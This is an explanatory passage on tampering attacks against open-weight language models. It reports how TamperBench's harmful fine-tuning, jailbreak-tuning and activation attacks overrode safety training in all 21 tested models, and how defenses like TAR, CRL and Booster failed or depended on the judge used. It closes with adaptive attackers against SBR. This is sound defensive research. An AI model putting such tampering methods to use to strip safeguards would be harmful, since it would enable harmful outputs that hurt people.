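Models with public weights can rely only on defenses applied before release. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 such models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened against attack, using nine kinds of tampering. Two fine-tune the model on harmless data to represent accidental tampering. Six fine-tune it on harmful data, and three of those are forms of jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful fine-tuning with the techniques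 of jailbreak prompts. The ninth disturbs the model's internal activations while it runs.

Their procedure gives the attacker a realistic chance to adjust the attack. For each combination of model and attack, they tried 40 training configurations and kept the one that produced the most harmful model while lowering its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than 10%. Without that limit, the search can select models so damaged that they would be of little use to an attacker even if they complied with every request. In one such case, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 59% to 18%.

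StrongREJECT scored replies to harmful requests, here on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher means more harmful. The most damaging attack on each of the 21 models produced a score above 0.74. For the undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the highest scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the most damaging attack on 14 of the 21. Larger models were no safer in a smaller set of tests, where harmful LoRA training produced scores of 0.86 for Qwen3-32B and 0.93 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

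No defense withstood all the attacks. Only two of the five hardened models showed some benefit: TAR, which simulates whole attacks during safety training, and CRL, which trains a model to keep its activations on harmful and harmless text apart. CRL lowered the average score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but the average after malicious attacks was 0.85 with or without it. Two of the benchmark's authors had helped design CRL, so they had no obvious reason to understate its performance.

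TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the released TAR model scored 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of that gap came from answers in the wrong format, and TAR's score rose to 24% when a judge model gave credit for them.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defenses themselves to each of three models with 8 billion parameters. On two models, Booster, CRL and two other methods changed the average harmfulness score after malicious attacks by no more than 0.04. T-Vaccine reduced the Llama models' general ability, from about 40% to below 10% on MMLU-Pro, but their average harmfulness after malicious attacks was still at least 0.70. T-Vaccine's designers had measured task performance only after further fine-tuning, so they may not have intended the model for general use before that.

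The defenses did better against a weaker attack, closer to the kind they were designed for, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. When Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster's settings for this attack, the harmfulness score fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. Against the full-strength LoRA attack, every version of Booster and TAR they tried, tuned or not, had a harmfulness score of at least 0.82. A defense that holds up in its original paper may therefore have been tested only against a weak attack.

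TAR's measured benefit also depends on the judge. The scores above come from GPT-4o-mini applying a written rubric. When a smaller model trained to imitate that rubric did the scoring, TAR averaged 0.41 under malicious attacks and the undefended model averaged 0.76. The smaller judge makes TAR look much more effective than GPT-4o-mini does, although it ranks most of the other models similarly.

Hossain and colleagues cite an earlier review by Casper and colleagues that found a similar gap across the field. Papers that propose a defense often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, but outside testers had confirmed resistance to several hundred steps at most.

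TamperBench measures only refusals. It doesn't test whether developers can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, for example by filtering the pretraining data. It also leaves out defenses that act during fine-tuning, such as SBR, Lisa and KL penalties, because nobody can enforce them once the weights are public.

### Attackers who know the defense

A company that keeps its weights private can enforce an anchor, but a hostile customer may know which defense the company uses and choose fine-tuning data to get around it. Nobody appears to have published a test of SBR against such an attacker.

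Lu and colleagues tested SBR against ordinary harmful examples and a standard backdoor, so the low scores in their table show how it performs against an attacker who isn't aware of it. Wang and colleagues tested their own defense, PACT, against training data built to exploit its reliance on refusal words. Attack success rose only slightly, but the designers of a defense may miss an attack that an outsider would find.

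An attacker who knows how the defense works is a greater threat to SBR than to a broader penalty, because SBR constrains only one activation for each of a few prompts. A provider could make those prompts harder to target by keeping them secret or changing them for every run, but a customer could still know that SBR constrains only the start of a reply. Until independent researchers test SBR against data chosen to exploit that limit, a provider should combine it with checks on the customer's data and on the finished model.
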